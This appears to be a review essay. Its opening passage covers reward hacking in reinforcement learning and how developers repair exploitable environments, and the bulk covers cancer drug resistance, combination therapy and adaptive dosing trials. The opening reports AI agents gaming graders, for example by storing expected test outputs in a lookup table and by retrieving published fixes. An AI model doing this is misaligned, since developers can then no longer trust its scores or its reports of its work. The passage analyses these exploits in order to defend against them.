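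The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen before. The developers repaired the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment. During the main training runs, they kept auditing the models' attempts and gave no reward for confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of attempts throughout.

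This is good evidence that useful exploits can become scarce, at least for a given set of tasks and a given searcher. A more capable model might find exploits that the agent missed, which is why the audits continued. The 2% includes only cheating that the grader confirmed. Xiaomi also reports no comparable run without the repairs, so it is unclear how much each safeguard contributed.

Early blocking may have a lasting effect on the model too. *SWE-Master* (2026) prevented its coding model from retrieving published fixes during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the model was later allowed to use the commands for retrieving them, its success rate fell from 61.4% to 58.4%. It tried to retrieve a fix in 28 cases and succeeded in 57% of them, so the exploit gave it no apparent advantage. The paper suggests that the model used the exploit poorly because it had never practised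 it.

Beigi and colleagues' model, by contrast, had already learned to cheat, and it quickly started cheating again once the incentive returned. The *SWE-Master* result comes from a model that had finished training, and further training that rewarded retrieved fixes could still teach it to find them.

### Blocking an exploit and removing what makes it pay

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping sources of reward hacking. If the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, developers need to change the rule. If the rule is reasonable but a flaw in the environment lets the model avoid the task, they need to fix the flaw. Either repair may stop only the exploit that someone noticed, or it may remove the advantage that many exploits share.

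One *Avalon-M1* task, in which agents had to write a compiler, shows the difference. One agent instead stored the expected results of the test programs in a table. The environment renamed variables and changed spacing in those programs to prevent this, but these changes did not affect the table lookups. The agent matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

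Zarov and colleagues found that deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time. A different table might have handled those changes too. They think the complete fix is to generate new programs for every submission, which would make any table of stored answers useless.

Changing the scoring rule can have the same effect. In a graphics task, 93% of one group of visible test cases were supposed to fail, so a program that reported failure every time collected much of the available score. Developers could ban such programs, but the next one might report success once in a while. For tasks that require telling valid cases from invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues recommend a measure called Youden's J:

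J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, although it would be right 93% of the time if 93% of cases were invalid. A program that guesses by tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 on average. The scoring no longer rewards either strategy, and the developers did not have to anticipate which programs would use them.

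This kind of repair requires a property that a computer can check, such as whether a program works on unseen cases. No equally exact check exists for helpful conversation or sound advice, so developers may have to keep penalising exploits there as they find them. The repair can also conflict with the task. The agents in *Avalon-M1* sometimes needed the internet to install software, so the developers could not disconnect them and had to allow or deny individual addresses and requests.

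## Combination therapy and how tumours escape a single drug

Reinforcement learning strengthens any exploit that still earns a reward, much as a cancer drug selects for any cell that it fails to kill. A tumour may shrink for months under a drug and then grow back from the cells that survived. In *combination therapy*, doctors give several drugs together so that few or no cells survive all of them. How well this works depends on where resistance comes from and whether one change in a cell can make it resistant to several drugs.

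### Three sources of resistance

Some resistant cells are present before treatment starts. Cells occasionally make errors, called mutations, when they copy their DNA. A tumour with a billion cells has been through billions of divisions, so a few of its cells probably have a mutation that protects them from the drug. The drug kills the other cells, and the protected ones keep growing.

Resistance can also arise during treatment. Cells that a drug will eventually kill may keep dividing for weeks, and any division can produce a resistant cell. A drug that shrinks the tumour slowly leaves time for more divisions.

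The third source needs no mutation. Cells control their growth through chains of proteins that activate one another, and blocking one protein can make others more active. Every cell with the proteins involved can respond like this, so the drug may hardly work even at first.

*Toward a Molecular Classification of Colorectal Cancer* reports that most melanomas with a mutation in the BRAF gene respond well to a drug that blocks the BRAF protein, then become resistant after six or seven months. Bowel cancers with the same mutation tend to resist the drug from the start.

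### How bowel cancer gets around a BRAF inhibitor

In a healthy cell, a growth signal reaches a receptor on the cell's surface, such as EGFR. The receptor activates a protein called RAS, which activates BRAF, then MEK, then ERK, and ERK promotes cell division. ERK also dampens the start of the chain, which limits the signal. The BRAF V600E mutation, found in about 10% of bowel cancers, leaves BRAF permanently active, so the cell keeps dividing without a signal from outside.

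*Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies*, a review of bowel cancer treatment, describes what happens when a drug blocks the mutant BRAF:

1. The activity of ERK falls.
2. ERK therefore dampens the start of the chain less.
3. Receptors, especially EGFR, activate RAS more strongly.
4. RAS makes proteins of the BRAF family join in pairs that the drug cannot block.
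5. These pairs reactivate the rest of the chain, and the cell goes on dividing.

In *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, Prahallad and colleagues (2012) searched for proteins whose loss would make the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib work better. They reduced the production of many signalling proteins in human cells, and EGFR stood out. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, which would explain why the drug works on them. When the researchers added EGFR to melanoma cells, the cells became resistant. Together, these results are strong evidence that EGFR causes the resistance. GEN's *Scientists Say EGFR Inhibitors Are the Answer to Vemurafenib Resistance in CRC* reports that vemurafenib and an EGFR inhibitor together held back growth much better than vemurafenib alone in mice with human bowel tumours. Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues (2012) independently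 reached the same explanation in *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling contributes to insensitivity*.

Two large trials then tested the combination in patients whose bowel cancer had spread. Both used encorafenib, which blocks BRAF, and cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. BEACON enrolled 665 patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment, and one group also received binimetinib, which blocks MEK. BREAKWATER enrolled patients not yet treated for advanced disease and added chemotherapy to the two drugs. The BEACON figures come from the review *Colorectal Cancer Heterogeneity and the Impact on Precision Medicine and Therapy Efficacy*. The BREAKWATER figures come from *Encorafenib, Cetuximab, and mFOLFOX6 in BRAF-Mutated Colorectal Cancer* (Elez, Yoshino and colleagues, 2025), except the response rates, which come from an earlier report, *Encorafenib, cetuximab and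 chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*.

| Trial and treatment | Patients who responded | Median time to progression or death | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON: cetuximab and chemotherapy | 2% | 1.5 months | 5.4 months |
| BEACON: encorafenib and cetuximab | 20% | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| BEACON: encorafenib, cetuximab and binimetinib | 26% | 4.3 months | 9.0 months |
| BREAKWATER: standard treatment | 40.0% | 7.1 months | 15.1 months |
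| BREAKWATER: encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy | 60.9% | 12.8 months | 30.3 months |

Every group in BEACON received cetuximab, so the trial does not show how much this EGFR blocker contributed. The evidence that it is needed comes from the laboratory work and from the poor results of BRAF inhibitors given alone. *Strategies for Overcoming Resistance in Tumours Harboring BRAF Mutations* reports a 5% response rate to vemurafenib in bowel cancer, compared with 60% to 80% in melanoma.

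In BREAKWATER, the combination doubled median survival, but serious side effects were somewhat more common (46.1% of patients against 38.9%). According to MD Anderson Cancer Center's *Triple therapy regimen significantly improves survival in BRAF V600E-mutated metastatic colorectal cancer* (2025), US regulators had already granted the combination accelerated approval in December 2024.

*Identifying Novel Actionable Targets in Colon Cancer* notes that patients on combinations that block both proteins still eventually develop resistance, through changes that switch the same chain back on. The second drug closes a route that most of the tumour's cells could use, but a rare cell may have another route.

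### Resistance in a tumour of a billion cells

A simple calculation shows why a second drug can help so much against rare resistant cells. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of being resistant to drug A. About 1,000 cells will then survive drug A. If the chance of resistance to drug B is also one in a million, and the two chances are independent, the expected number of cells that resist both is

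1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001

Only about one such tumour in a thousand would contain a cell that both drugs miss.

*Cross-resistance* means that one change in a cancer cell protects it against more than one drug. For example, some cells make large amounts of a pump that expels several drugs. If a single mutation protects against both A and B, and one cell in 100 million has it, the tumour contains about 10 doubly resistant cells. That is 10,000 times as many as when each drug requires a separate mutation, even though this mutation is a hundred times rarer than resistance to either drug.

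Improving the drugs separately would not help much. If resistance to A and to B each became ten times rarer, the expected number of cells with two separate mutations would fall to 0.00001, but the 10 cross-resistant cells would remain.

The calculation also shows why signal rewiring is so damaging. If every cell can get around drug A without a mutation, the chance of resistance to A is 1 rather than 1 in a million. Adding an unrelated drug B then leaves 1,000 surviving cells, as many as if the patient had taken B alone. An EGFR blocker helps because it closes the route around the BRAF inhibitor.

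### Giving two drugs together or one after the other

Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, built a more realistic model in which cells divide, die and mutate at random. They based its growth rates mainly on 20 melanoma patients taking vemurafenib. Cells divide at a rate of b = 0.14 per day and die at a rate of d = 0.13 per day, so the tumour grows by about 1% a day. Treatment raises the death rate to 0.17 in any cell sensitive to at least one of the drugs. About 50 possible mutations protect against each drug, and each mutation occurs with probability u = 10⁻⁹ per division.

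Because cells die almost as often as they divide, most new mutants leave no lasting descendants. The chance that a new cell's line survives is s = 1 − d/b, or about 7%. For a tumour of M cells, Bozic and colleagues define

μ = (u/s) ln(Ms)

which is the expected share of cells with any one particular mutation. With a billion cells, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows what their formulas then give.

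| Treatment | Formula | Expected resistant cells at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One drug, 50 resistance mutations | M × 50 × μ | about 12,700 |
| Two drugs, 50 mutations each, none shared | M × 50 × 50 × μ² | about 0.16 |
| The same two drugs, plus one shared mutation | M × μ | about 250 |

Some tumours can still be eliminated even though the average is 250 resistant cells. A mutation that occurs early leaves many descendants, so a few tumours with huge numbers of resistant cells raise the average. In other tumours, the resistant cells are few and die out by chance. The expected number of cross-resistant lines that arise before treatment and survive is M × u = 1, so the chance that there are none is e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance that none arises during treatment is 72%. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 26%, which is how often the two drugs together eliminated a billion-cell tumour in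 the model. Without the shared mutation, they succeeded 99.9% of the time.

Giving the same drugs one after the other always failed, with or without a shared mutation. In this version, doctors switch to the second drug when the tumour has grown back to a billion cells. By then nearly all the cells resist the first drug, so the second has to work alone against a full-sized tumour, in which thousands of cells are likely to resist it too.

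Most patients with advanced cancer have several tumours, and a cure has to eliminate them all. Bozic and colleagues estimated the total number of cancer cells in 22 patients from scans and applied the model to each. In the model, a single drug failed in every patient. When no single mutation could cause resistance to both drugs, the chance that a two-drug combination would fail was 0.1% in the patient with the fewest cancer cells and 28% in the patient with the most. When one such mutation was possible, the chance of failure rose to 68% in the patient with the fewest cells, and failure was practically certain in 19 of the 22.

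The model behind these figures assumes that resistant cells grow as fast during treatment as before it, that patients can tolerate both drugs at effective doses, and that resistance comes only from mutations. It therefore leaves out the rewiring seen in bowel cancer, and it also omits the immune system. Making each resistance mutation slow growth by up to 10% barely changed the results for a billion-cell tumour.

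The timing of the switch matters more. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* simulated sequential treatment in which the second drug starts at the best moment instead of after a relapse. Giving both drugs together still did better when there was no cross-resistance, except at the lowest dose, where the combination never eliminated the cancer. But in a 2026 version of the model, sequential treatment did better when cross-resistance was strong. Giving both drugs at once made cross-resistant cells spread quickly. Under the first drug alone, cells resistant only to that drug, which the second drug could still kill, spread much more than cross-resistant cells. The advantage of simultaneous treatment therefore depends on choosing drugs that do not share resistance mutations.

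### Low cross-resistance in a lymphoma treatment

Doctors developed some of the most successful combinations by trial and error, before anyone could measure cross-resistance on a large scale. One is R-CHOP, five drugs that together often cure diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. The drugs are rituximab, cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin, vincristine and prednisone, and they attack cells in different ways. For instance, cyclophosphamide damages DNA, while vincristine interferes with the structures that pull a dividing cell's chromosomes apart.

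Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019), in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, tested how far resistance to one of these drugs overlaps with resistance to the others. They caused random mutations in lymphoma cells, gave a million of them individual DNA barcodes and let them multiply. They divided the cells among several cultures and treated each culture with one drug. A barcode that became at least ten times more common marked a resistant family of cells, or clone.

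Between 2,000 and 13,000 clones resisted each of the four drugs that killed cells in the laboratory. Only 30 to 300 resisted any pair, at most 10 resisted any three, and none resisted all four.

Some overlap is bound to occur by chance, so Palmer and colleagues used a measure that runs from 0, for chance overlap, to 1, for the most overlap possible:

ξ = (observed − chance) / (maximum − chance)

In a made-up example, 5,000 clones in a million resist drug A and 5,000 resist drug B. By chance alone, 25 clones would resist both, and at most 5,000 could. If 105 resist both, ξ is (105 − 25)/(5,000 − 25), or 0.016. This is also the average Palmer and colleagues found across the combinations they tested. As a check, they compared two experiments with vincristine alone, at different doses, and got 0.69, where complete overlap would give 1. The method therefore misses some overlap, but not nearly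 enough to explain a value of 0.016.

They also turned thousands of genes down or up, one at a time, to look for changes that protect cells against several drugs. Turning down any one of four genes protected against three drugs, but no single gene gave protection against all four. In a leukaemia cell line that was easier to modify, turning up any one of four genes protected against all three drugs tested. Two of these genes help make glutathione, a substance that helps cells withstand chemotherapy. Only a few genetic changes therefore produce broad cross-resistance.

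The drugs did not need to strengthen one another. Palmer and colleagues found no significant *synergy* (an effect greater than the drugs' separate effects would predict). Cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin even made vincristine much less effective, probably because damaged cells stop before reaching the stage of division at which vincristine kills them.

Drugs with separate resistance can still achieve a great deal by multiplication. If each of five drugs kills 99% of cells, and survival of one drug is unrelated to survival of the others, a tumour of 10 billion cells shrinks to

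10¹⁰ × 0.01⁵ = 1 cell

If one of the drugs does nothing in a particular patient, 100 cells remain. This may help explain why R-CHOP cures many patients but not all.

The experiments used cells in culture, where prednisone's active form slowed their growth without killing them and rituximab could act through only one of its several mechanisms. They establish that resistance to these drugs overlaps very little, as the theory requires for a curative combination, but they do not prove that this low overlap is why patients are cured.

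### When different patients respond to different drugs

A drug combination can improve a trial's results even if no patient benefits from more than one of the drugs. Palmer and Sorger (2017) call this *independent drug action* in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*. Each patient does as well as they would have on whichever single drug works best for them, and the combination helps because doctors do not know in advance which drug that is.

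Their main example is a melanoma trial of two immunotherapies. Tumours shrank substantially in 24% of patients who took ipilimumab and 54% of those who took nivolumab. If the two responses are unrelated, the share of patients who respond to at least one drug should be

1 − (0.76 × 0.46) = 65%

The same share responded to the combination. The median time before the cancer progressed was three months on ipilimumab, seven on nivolumab and more than 12 on both. Palmer and Sorger predicted 14 months on both if responses to the two drugs were unrelated, and slightly less if they were weakly related, without assuming that the drugs help each other.

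Independent action alone could explain about two thirds of the combinations they examined. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* later tested a similar model on 18 combinations and could not reject it for 12 of them. Failure to reject a model is weaker than positive evidence for it, especially in small trials. But Ling and Huang (2020) used independent action in *Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens* to predict whether combinations would significantly improve patients' outcomes, and were right in more than 84% of 26 trials.

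This explanation weakens the case for always giving drugs together. If each patient benefits from only one drug, taking the drugs in turn could work as well, provided the patient stays healthy enough to take the second. In one bowel cancer comparison, cetuximab extended survival by about as much when patients took it after chemotherapy had failed as when they took it with their first chemotherapy. However, many patients never reach a second treatment. *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens* (Schlachter, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of advanced bladder cancer in which only 43% of patients received one.

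Independent action cannot explain the cures in lymphoma. Single drugs cure few, if any, lymphoma patients, so giving each patient their best single drug would not produce cure rates as high as 80%. Palmer and Sorger treat curable blood cancers as an exception for this reason.

A newer model is intermediate between the two explanations. *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer* (2023) adds the benefit of each patient's weaker drug to that of the stronger one. If a patient's cancer would progress after seven months on drug A and after five on drug B, independent action predicts seven months on both. The additive model adds the two periods, then subtracts about two months for the time before the first scan, when a cancer that never responded would still count as stable. It therefore predicts about ten months. Of the combinations that US regulators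 approved for advanced cancers between 1995 and 2020, 95% did no better than the additive model predicted. Schlachter and colleagues add that 27% did significantly worse. Most successful combinations therefore seem to combine drugs that work by themselves, with little sign that the drugs amplify one another.

### Toxicity and combinations that did not help

Doctors cannot keep adding cancer drugs, because the drugs also harm healthy tissue and patients can tolerate only so much. Doctors usually give chemotherapy at the *maximum tolerated dose*, the highest dose that does not cause unacceptable side effects. Strobl, Gallaher and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*, trace this practice to 1960s experiments on mice with leukaemia. One large dose killed more cancer cells and cured more mice than small daily doses that added up to more of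 the drug.

Doctors may have to lower the doses of two drugs given together if both damage the same organ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either drug kills 99.9% of cancer cells at full dose, leaving one in 1,000. If each kills 99% at the reduced dose, one cell in 10,000 survives both, which is better than one drug at full dose. If each kills only 90%, one cell in 100 survives, ten times as many as with one drug at full dose. Patients can take the drugs in R-CHOP together at close to full dose because the drugs mostly cause different side effects.

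When patients cannot tolerate two drugs at once, doctors can alternate them. In the 1980s, Goldie and Coldman proved that rapid alternation gives the best chance of a cure in a model where resistance arises by random mutation. Strobl and colleagues report only limited clinical support for rapid alternation, which suggests that resistance is usually more complicated than in that model. Other doctors adjust doses to keep some drug-sensitive cells alive so that they compete with the resistant ones.

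Adding drugs can also fail to improve survival. Lymphoma treatment improved as doctors moved from three drugs to four and then to the five in R-CHOP, but the seven-drug combination ProMACE-CytaBOM did no better than the four-drug CHOP. Palmer and colleagues suggest that some of the seven drugs may have been ineffective in many patients, may have been subject to the same resistance as the others, or may have led doctors to reduce doses.

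In BEACON, the third drug seemed to add a little survival at first, but with longer follow-up, median survival was 9.3 months with either two drugs or three. *Real-World Evidence as a Driver of Precision Oncology and Personalized Therapeutic Sequencing* notes that the third drug did add side effects. This drug blocks MEK, which belongs to the same signalling chain as BRAF and EGFR, so a change that restores signalling further along could defeat all three drugs.

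Schlachter and colleagues found two reasons why drug combinations failed in advanced bladder cancer. In the DANUBE trial, a pair of immunotherapies did no better than chemotherapy. The result matched the sum of the two drugs' separate effects, but one of them did very little alone. In two other trials, immunotherapy plus chemotherapy that included either cisplatin or carboplatin was not significantly better than chemotherapy alone. The combination did about as well as the additive model predicted in patients who took cisplatin, but significantly worse in those who took carboplatin. Doctors chose which of the two drugs each patient received, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but survival did improve in a later trial that allowed only cisplatin.

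## Adaptive therapy and the management of resistant cells

Combination therapy works best when no cell can survive all the drugs. In many advanced cancers some cells always survive, and the maximum tolerated dose may then do harm as well as good. Before treatment, sensitive and resistant cells compete for space and nutrients. A high dose kills the sensitive cells, usually the large majority, and the resistant ones can then grow without competitors, an effect called *competitive release*.

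*Adaptive therapy* means changing the dose as the tumour responds, so that drug-sensitive cells stay alive and compete with resistant ones. In the most tested version, doctors treat until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, pause while it regrows, then treat again. This approach aims to control an incurable cancer for longer, but it leaves the patient with a larger tumour in the meantime.

### A model of two competing populations

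Ecologists describe competition between species with the Lotka-Volterra equations. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, applied them to sensitive cells (S) and resistant cells (R) in prostate cancer:

dS/dt = b × r_S × S × [1 − (S + α_SR R) / K_S]

dR/dt = b × r_R × R × [1 − (R + α_RS S) / K_R]

The left-hand sides are the daily changes in the two populations. The growth rates are r_S and r_R, and b scales both. K_S and K_R are carrying capacities, the largest populations the tissue can support. α_RS measures how strongly one sensitive cell holds back the resistant population, compared with one more resistant cell. α_SR measures the effect in the other direction.

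Zhang and colleagues set both capacities to 10,000 in arbitrary units and assumed that the drug cuts K_S to 1,000 and leaves K_R unchanged. They fixed α_SR at 1 and estimated from patients' data that α_RS was about 6.

Suppose a tumour starts with 4,000 sensitive and 100 resistant cells. The table shows the square bracket in the second equation, which is the resistant cells' growth as a share of its maximum. A negative value means they are dying out. For simplicity, R stays at 100 throughout.

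| Sensitive cells | α_RS = 6 | α_RS = 2 | α_RS = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | −141% | 19% | 59% |
| 2,000 | −21% | 59% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 79% | 89% |
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

When treatment starts, K_S drops to 1,000 and the sensitive cells begin to die. Doctors stop treatment when 2,000 sensitive cells are left. If α_RS is 6, the resistant cells decline throughout treatment. During the pause, K_S returns to 10,000, the sensitive cells multiply, and the resistant cells decline faster. The tumour returns to its original size with fewer resistant cells than before.

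If doctors keep giving the drug instead, the sensitive population falls below about 1,650 and the resistant cells start to grow. Once there are more than 1,000 resistant cells, the sensitive cells cannot recover while the drug is present, and the tumour ends up entirely resistant.

Before their trial, Zhang and colleagues assumed that α_RS was about 2. At that value, the resistant cells in this example grow throughout the cycle, though more slowly when there are many sensitive cells, so pausing treatment only delays failure. In their original simulations, treatment failed after 2 to 20 cycles. With a value of 6, three or four well-timed cycles nearly eliminated the resistant cells, and control could in theory last indefinitely.

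Much therefore depends on how strongly the cells compete, and the evidence for this number is indirect. Zhang and colleagues assumed that it was the same in every patient. West, Adler and colleagues (2023) note in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* that several quite different models fit prostate cancer data reasonably well, and that such data may be too coarse to measure the strength of competition.

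### The abiraterone pilot

Prostate cancer suits adaptive therapy because a blood test for PSA, a protein its cells release, gives a rough measure of the tumour's size. Most prostate cancers depend on testosterone, so doctors first treat them by cutting off the main supply. Some cancers then grow again because their cells make their own testosterone. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme the cells need to make it.

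Between 2015 and 2019, Zhang and colleagues enrolled 17 men at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. All had advanced cancer that had resumed growing despite the first treatment, and abiraterone had then cut each man's PSA by more than half. The researchers stopped the drug at that point, restarted it when PSA returned to its level before abiraterone, and repeated this cycle until scans showed the cancer growing despite the drug. For comparison, they used the records of 16 men at the same centre who had responded equally well at first and took abiraterone continuously.

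Median time to progression was 33.5 months with adaptive dosing and 14.3 months with continuous dosing, and median survival was 58.5 and 31.3 months. By the time of the report, all 16 men in the comparison group had died, while seven of the 17 in the adaptive group were alive and four were still cycling on and off abiraterone after more than four years. On average, men in the adaptive group were off the drug for 46% of their time in the trial.

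Zhang and colleagues think that most of the adaptive group eventually progressed because they had too much treatment. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, and scans were only every three months. Some men therefore stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had fallen far enough to stop, in some cases to less than a tenth of its starting value. In simulations, stopping promptly gave much longer control, and restarting late did little harm. Stopping after a 20% fall in PSA worked better than waiting for a 50% fall, and waiting for an 80% fall worked worse.

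### Objections to the comparison

These men were not randomly assigned to their treatment. The comparison group consisted of men who could have joined the trial but chose standard dosing, and they may have differed from the volunteers in ways that affect survival. The first report on the trial, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017), states that some men in the comparison group were treated before the trial opened, but the later papers describe all of them as men who chose standard care.

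That first report covered only 11 patients but concluded that adaptive dosing was significantly better. Mistry (2021) objected in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* that the report gave no information about the comparison group's health. Several blood measurements, including haemoglobin and the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, help predict how well men do on abiraterone, so a difference in these between the groups could explain the result.

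Mistry also rejected a second comparison, with 546 men from an earlier trial of continuous abiraterone. The pilot admitted only men whose PSA had already fallen by more than half, whereas the earlier trial enrolled men before their first dose, including some who would never respond. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until someone had run a good randomised trial.

*Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) called these concerns legitimate and both comparison groups imperfect. It showed that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. Haemoglobin was above 10 in both groups, but doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, so the two groups could not be compared on that measure. The researchers had planned a randomised follow-up, but by then doctors had begun to use abiraterone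 at an earlier stage of the disease, and the team started another adaptive trial at that stage instead.

Another problem is the definition of progression, which counted only growth during treatment. If a scan showed growth during a pause, a man in the adaptive group restarted abiraterone and could return to cycling once the cancer had shrunk. This definition is a sensible test for resistance, but it gave the adaptive group a second chance that men on continuous treatment could not have.

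Survival does not have this problem. The death rate was 59% lower in the adaptive group, although with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 80%. The groups differed by 27 months in median survival and 19 months in median time to progression. Subtracting one difference from the other gives only a rough comparison, but the extra months might reflect the adaptive group's better health at the start or better treatment after progression. The survival gap is too large to ignore, but without randomisation we can't tell how much of it came from the pauses in treatment.

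### Earlier trials of intermittent treatment

Doctors had already tested pauses in hormone treatment on a much larger scale. *EORTC 2238 “De-Escalate”*, a paper introducing a new trial of such pauses, counts nine randomised trials of intermittent therapy. These trials used rules less closely tailored to each patient and usually began with many months of continuous treatment.

One of the largest trials of intermittent treatment, SWOG 9346, gave men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer seven months of hormone treatment. If their PSA fell below 4 nanograms per millilitre, the researchers randomly assigned them to continue or to pause. Those who paused usually restarted when their PSA passed 20. According to *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease*, median survival among the 1,535 men analysed was 5.8 years with continuous treatment and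 5.1 years with intermittent treatment. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out that pausing was worse. The FinnProstate trial randomised 554 men after 24 weeks of treatment. Prostate cancer killed 43% of those on intermittent treatment and 47% of those on continuous treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Supporters of adaptive therapy attribute the trial results to the long first course of treatment. In *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022), they report simulations in which seven months of treatment killed nearly all the sensitive cells. Pausing treatment then made no difference because few sensitive cells were left to compete with the resistant ones. The simulations fit the trial results, but the researchers built the model after those results were available, so the fit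 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Their own second trial does not fit the explanation very well. It enrolled men whose cancer still responded to the first kind of hormone treatment, and it shortened the first course to 12 to 16 weeks to spare sensitive cells. PSA still fell by more than 90% in all 16 men. Two of them then went over a year without treatment or progression, and both had no visible cancer left on their scans. If a large sensitive population were holding the resistant cells back, men with such deep responses should have done worse, though two patients are weak evidence. After a median of 26 months, only two of the 16 had progressed on scans during treatment, but the trial had no comparison group.

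Pauses in treatment have a better record in bowel cancer. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, cite the IMPROVE trial as evidence that breaks during first-line treatment can extend survival and reduce side effects. They also describe the CHRONOS study, which used tumour DNA in the blood to find patients whose resistant cells had disappeared during a break from EGFR-blocking treatment. Some of these patients then responded to the same kind of drug again, which adaptive therapy requires.

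### Randomised trials of adaptive dosing

The ANZadapt trial comes closest to answering Mistry. It randomly assigns men with advanced prostate cancer to continuous or adaptive treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Cancer SA's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* describes the same rule for stopping and restarting treatment that the pilot used. *Adaptive cancer therapy* (Valcz, Gatenby and colleagues, 2025) gives the planned size as 168 men. In August 2026, the *ANZadapt* page of the trial's organiser, ANZUP, listed the trial as in follow-up, with no results.

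A second randomised trial, ACTOv, aims to enrol 80 women with ovarian cancer that has returned after chemotherapy. It adjusts the dose of carboplatin according to CA125, a blood marker. Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian Cancer* still listed it as recruiting in August 2026. Two smaller efforts in melanoma use tumour DNA in the blood to guide treatment. The case for adaptive therapy in patients therefore depends mainly on the 17 men in the abiraterone pilot.

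### The conditions adaptive therapy needs

Adaptive therapy makes sense only if resistant cells are already present and the maximum tolerated dose cannot eliminate them. If every cell is sensitive, a high dose might cure the patient, and holding back would give up that chance and leave more cells alive to divide and mutate. *Range-Bounded Adaptive Therapy in Metastatic Prostate Cancer* (Brady-Nicholls and Enderling, 2022) warns that when few resistant cells exist at the start, new resistance could make adaptive dosing fail sooner than standard dosing. High doses also work better against cancers whose cells grow poorly when few are left, because treatment can push the population below the number it needs to recover.

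For adaptive therapy to work, the sensitive cells must also hold back the resistant ones. Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, expected adaptive dosing to outperform continuous dosing in mice with human lung tumours, but it clearly did worse. They gave one group continuous treatment, with a dose of alectinib every weekday. In another group, they stopped the drug once the tumour had shrunk by a quarter and restarted it when the tumour had regained half of what it had lost. Mice survived for an average of 221 days on continuous treatment, 127 on adaptive treatment and 52 without treatment.

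In four of the five untreated mice, an exponential model fitted the tumour's growth better than a model in which growth slows as space runs out. The cells were apparently not yet competing much, so sparing the sensitive ones brought little benefit. The experiment used five mice per group, one cell line and animals without a working immune system, so it cannot show what would happen in patients. Some of the researchers had worked on the abiraterone pilot, which makes scepticism about the method a less likely explanation for the result.

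Adaptive dosing did much better than standard treatment in a mouse study of ovarian cancer that Valcz and colleagues describe. The researchers started with a mix of four sensitive cells to every resistant one. Median survival was 11.25 weeks on standard treatment, while too few mice died on adaptive treatment to calculate a median.

Pressley and colleagues suspect a second reason for the failure in lung cancer. Their model treats resistance as a trait that any cell can turn up or down, and cells gained it during treatment faster than they lost it during pauses. When the researchers simulated cells that lost resistance at least five times as readily as they gained it, adaptive dosing generally did better than continuous dosing. If treatment quickly makes sensitive cells resistant and they are slow to change back, there is no sensitive population to preserve, which seriously limits adaptive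 dosing against cancers that resist a drug by rewiring their signals.

Doctors also need a marker that tracks the tumour closely enough to time the pauses. PSA is convenient, but it does not show how many of the remaining cells are resistant, and the pilot's model assumed that sensitive and resistant cells release equal amounts of it. Scans also cannot show how many cells are resistant, and they are harder to repeat often. Tumour DNA in the blood can indicate both the amount of cancer and its make-up, so Wu and colleagues expect it to extend adaptive therapy to other cancers.

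Finally, the patient has to be able to live with the cancer that remains. West and colleagues describe a trade-off in most models, in which treatments that delay resistance for longer also leave a larger average tumour. Brady-Nicholls and Enderling simulated letting PSA rise above its starting level before each treatment, which lengthened control in 11 of 16 patients. But in one of those 11, PSA more than tripled within two months during the last pause, from 114 to 382. In a real patient, such a rise could mean new metastases and bone pain.

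### Whether resistance must carry a cost

Resistance may slow a cell's growth when no drug is present, for example because pumping out a drug uses energy. Zhang and colleagues treat this slower growth as essential to adaptive therapy, and argue that sensitive cells must be fitter without the drug because they dominate the tumour before treatment. But resistant cells could be rare because the mutations are rare. In the model by Bozic and colleagues, resistant cells grow as fast as sensitive cells and still make up a tiny share of the tumour.

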